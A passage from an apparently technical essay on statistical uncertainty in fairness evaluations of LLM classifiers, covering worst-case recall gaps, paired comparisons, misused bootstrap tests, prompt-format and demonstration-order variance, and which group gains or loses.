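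Chance alone tends to produce an even larger gap when the measure is the worst of several. Among eight independent gaps with this standard error and no true difference, the largest averages 1.78 standard errors, or 4.0 points, and exceeds 6.2 points in one test out of 20. On the biographies, Llama 2 70B-chat's 1-GAP of 94.6 with random demonstrations, a gap of 5.4 points, is therefore no evidence of inequality.

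The same calculation casts some doubt on what the published score measures. Llama 2 13B-chat scored 98.4 without demonstrations. If that is the worst score among eight occupations, a classifier with an equal recall of 85% for both groups would score that high in only about one test in 180. The model may have been lucky, or its recall may have been close to 0% or 100% in most occupations. The score may also cover only one occupation, since the formula used by Aguirre and colleagues does not rule this out. Reporting the signed gap for each of the eight occupations would have settled the question.

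These figures assume that the biographies are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. That is reasonable for biographies of different people, but not for sentences built from the same template. For such data, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. If answers within each of BBQ's 325 templates had a correlation of 0.1, an average over all its questions would be only as precise as an average over about 3,100 independent questions.

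### Comparing each item with itself

Both prompts face the same easy and hard biographies, so much of the sampling error cancels when each biography is compared with itself. Take these invented results for 1,000 physicians:

| Group | Right under both | Right only with examples | Right only without | Wrong under both | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 83% → 88% |
| Women | 395 | 25 | 25 | 55 | 84% → 84% |

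Men's recall went from one point below women's to four points above it, a change of five points. If $b$ people in a group of $n$ became right and $c$ became wrong, the variance of the group's change in recall is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]$$

Adding the variances for men and women gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the change in the gap, and an interval from 1.0 to 9.0. Treating the four recalls as separate samples would give a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval from −1.3 to 11.3, and the change would be missed because that interval includes zero.

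The precision depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong. If 5% switch in each group, the interval is about ±2.8 points, and if 10% do, it is ±3.9. If the two sets of answers were unrelated and both had 85% recall, 25.5% would switch, the interval would be ±6.3 points, and pairing would bring no benefit. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points when 10% switch would take about 1,900 people per group.

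Repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. With 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant difference in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. Also averaging over repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. This matters for classifiers that generate text at temperature 1.0, such as those tested by Aguirre and colleagues.

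With random demonstrations, the 1-GAP scores of the five competent models on the biographies changed by −1.4, +1.4, −5.2, −8.2 and +9.2 points. Aguirre and colleagues do not report how many answers switched, so readers cannot calculate paired intervals. If each score is treated as the gap in one occupation, the two changes of 1.4 points are too small to interpret even if only 5% of answers switched. Llama 2 13B-chat had the drop of 5.2 points. Its macro-F1 rose by 20 points, so many of its answers must have switched, and the drop could be chance. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the two largest changes, though a different set of demonstrations might have produced a different result.

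### Resampling does not create new people

The spread of recall across bootstrap resamples estimates the standard error of recall. Drawing more resamples makes that estimate less noisy but does not reduce the standard error itself, because the resamples contain no new people.

The fairness test that Aguirre and colleagues used instead treats every resample as a fresh observation. With $B$ resamples per group, an observed gap $\Delta$ and an honest standard error $s$, the test statistic is roughly

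$$z \approx \sqrt{B}\,\frac{\Delta}{s}$$

A one-point gap with a standard error of 2.26 points has an honest value of 0.44, far below the 1.96 needed for significance, but 1,000 resamples raise it to about 14. An approximate calculation for two groups with truly equal recall shows how often such a test would call the classifier unfair:

| Resamples per group | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
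| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

A sound test would wrongly flag a fair classifier 5% of the time. On the biographies, the only classifiers that passed the published test had a 1-GAP of 100.0. LLaMA 13B without demonstrations scored 99.8, a difference of one biography in 500, and failed.

Ordinary bootstrap intervals work for a signed difference between two large groups, but not for the widest gap or any other measure that cannot go below zero. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. The true variance was zero, but none of the 1,000 intervals included it. Sampling makes equal groups look different, and resampling adds nearly as much noise again. Subtracting the noise from both gave intervals that included zero 99.7% of the time.

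A simple alternative for testing the widest of eight gaps is a permutation test, which shuffles the genders among the biographies within each occupation, recalculates the widest gap, and repeats this a thousand times. If the shuffled data often produce a gap as wide as the real one, the test gives no good evidence of unequal recall.

### How far wording, order and seed move the scores

Intervals based on test items don't include the variation that comes from prompt choices. In the largest recent test of these choices, *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on BBQ. They combined 11 ways of presenting the options with two output orders, answer first or reasons first, and ran each of the 22 formats five times. For the median combination of model and bias category,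 format accounted for 61% of the variance in bias scores on ambiguous questions and 55% on unambiguous ones.

These shares are somewhat inflated. With 22 formats and five runs each, format would appear to explain about 19% of the variance even if it had no effect, and correcting for this lowers the two medians to about 52% and 44%. The total variance also leaves out data noise, because every run used the same questions. The range of scores is easier to interpret. On a scale from −1 to 1, GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score for ambiguous questions about age was 0.04 in its fairest format and 0.20 in its most biased one. Tang and colleagues also report that some scores changed sign, but in their table for this model, those scores never went more than 0.005 past zero, so the biases vanished in some formats rather than reversing.

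Rewording a prompt can by itself change a bias score too. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models the same questions in five equivalent wordings, and each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 points. Part of this variation was prediction noise, since 6.3% of the judgements changed when the same wording was repeated three times, compared with 10.5% across three wordings. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, GPT-4.1-mini's score on ambiguous English questions ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings, though the model leaned towards the stereotype in all three.

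Other tests found much less sensitivity. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes less than 0.5% of the variance in a safety benchmark to prompt wording, and accuracy on a general-knowledge test ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that fairness was mostly consistent across rewordings of questions about images, with a few extreme exceptions. The answer format may explain some of the disagreement, since Messing kept it constant while Tang and colleagues varied it. If the format differs between the zero-shot and few-shot prompts, its effect could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the examples.

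The best recent measurements of how examples affect a classifier concern accuracy rather than fairness. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each, on 500 items per dataset, with 14 open models and GPT-5 nano. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders of the same demonstrations and 2.3 points across different sets. How much the gap between groups varies depends on whether the groups' results rise and fall together. If recall for men and recall for women varied independently, each with a standard deviation of two points, the gap would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Aguirre and colleagues left the effects of order and format on fairness to future work.

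*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) shows how misleading one run can be, although it concerns training rather than prompting. It compared six versions of a speech model that differed only in their training seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread between versions was 2.7 times wider than the bootstrap interval from a single version, and testing more speakers would not have revealed this.

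The change in the gap also depends on which set of examples is used. Suppose that the change has a standard error of 2 points from the choice of biographies and a standard deviation of 3 points between sets of examples. As an estimate of the effect of examples in general, the result from one set has a standard error of $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.6$ points, and adding biographies cannot bring it below 3. Using ten sets reduces the standard error to $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2/10} \approx 2.2$ points.

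### Did one group gain or did the other lose?

Two sets of examples can widen a gap equally and have opposite effects on the disadvantaged group. In this invented case, each group again has 500 physicians:

| Prompt | Men's recall | Women's recall | Gap | Physicians found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 790 |
| Examples A | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 850 |
| Examples B | 82% | 72% | 10 points | 770 |

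Example sets A and B both lower 1-GAP from 98 to 90. With set A, the classifier finds 50 more men and 10 more women. With set B, it finds 10 more men and 30 fewer women.

If physicians benefit from being found, as in a public directory, there is a good case for keeping set A and looking for more examples that help women. Going back to the zero-shot prompt would nearly close the gap, but only by missing 60 more physicians, ten of them women. The same case can't be made for set B, which makes women worse off and finds fewer physicians overall.

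The choice is harder if the people found compete for a fixed number of interviews. Women make up 49.4% of the physicians the zero-shot prompt finds, 47.1% with set A and 46.8% with set B. If the recruiter picks interviewees at random from the list, women lose almost as many interviews with set A as with set B, even though set A finds more of them.

One group can also gain while another loses, as happened with OPT-6.7B on sad sentences in the emotion test by Guo and colleagues. Recall rose 36 points for women and fell 26 points for men, a 62-point swing in women's favour. Only the fall for men is a reason to say that the examples directly harmed anyone.

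Each group's change needs its own confidence interval to show whether it is a clear gain or loss. If 10% of answers switch in a group of 500, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points, so the women's six-point loss with set B is clear, but the men's two-point gain could be due to chance. Even when a group's overall result doesn't change, some of its members can be worse off, like the 25 women in the paired example whom the classifier recognised only without examples.
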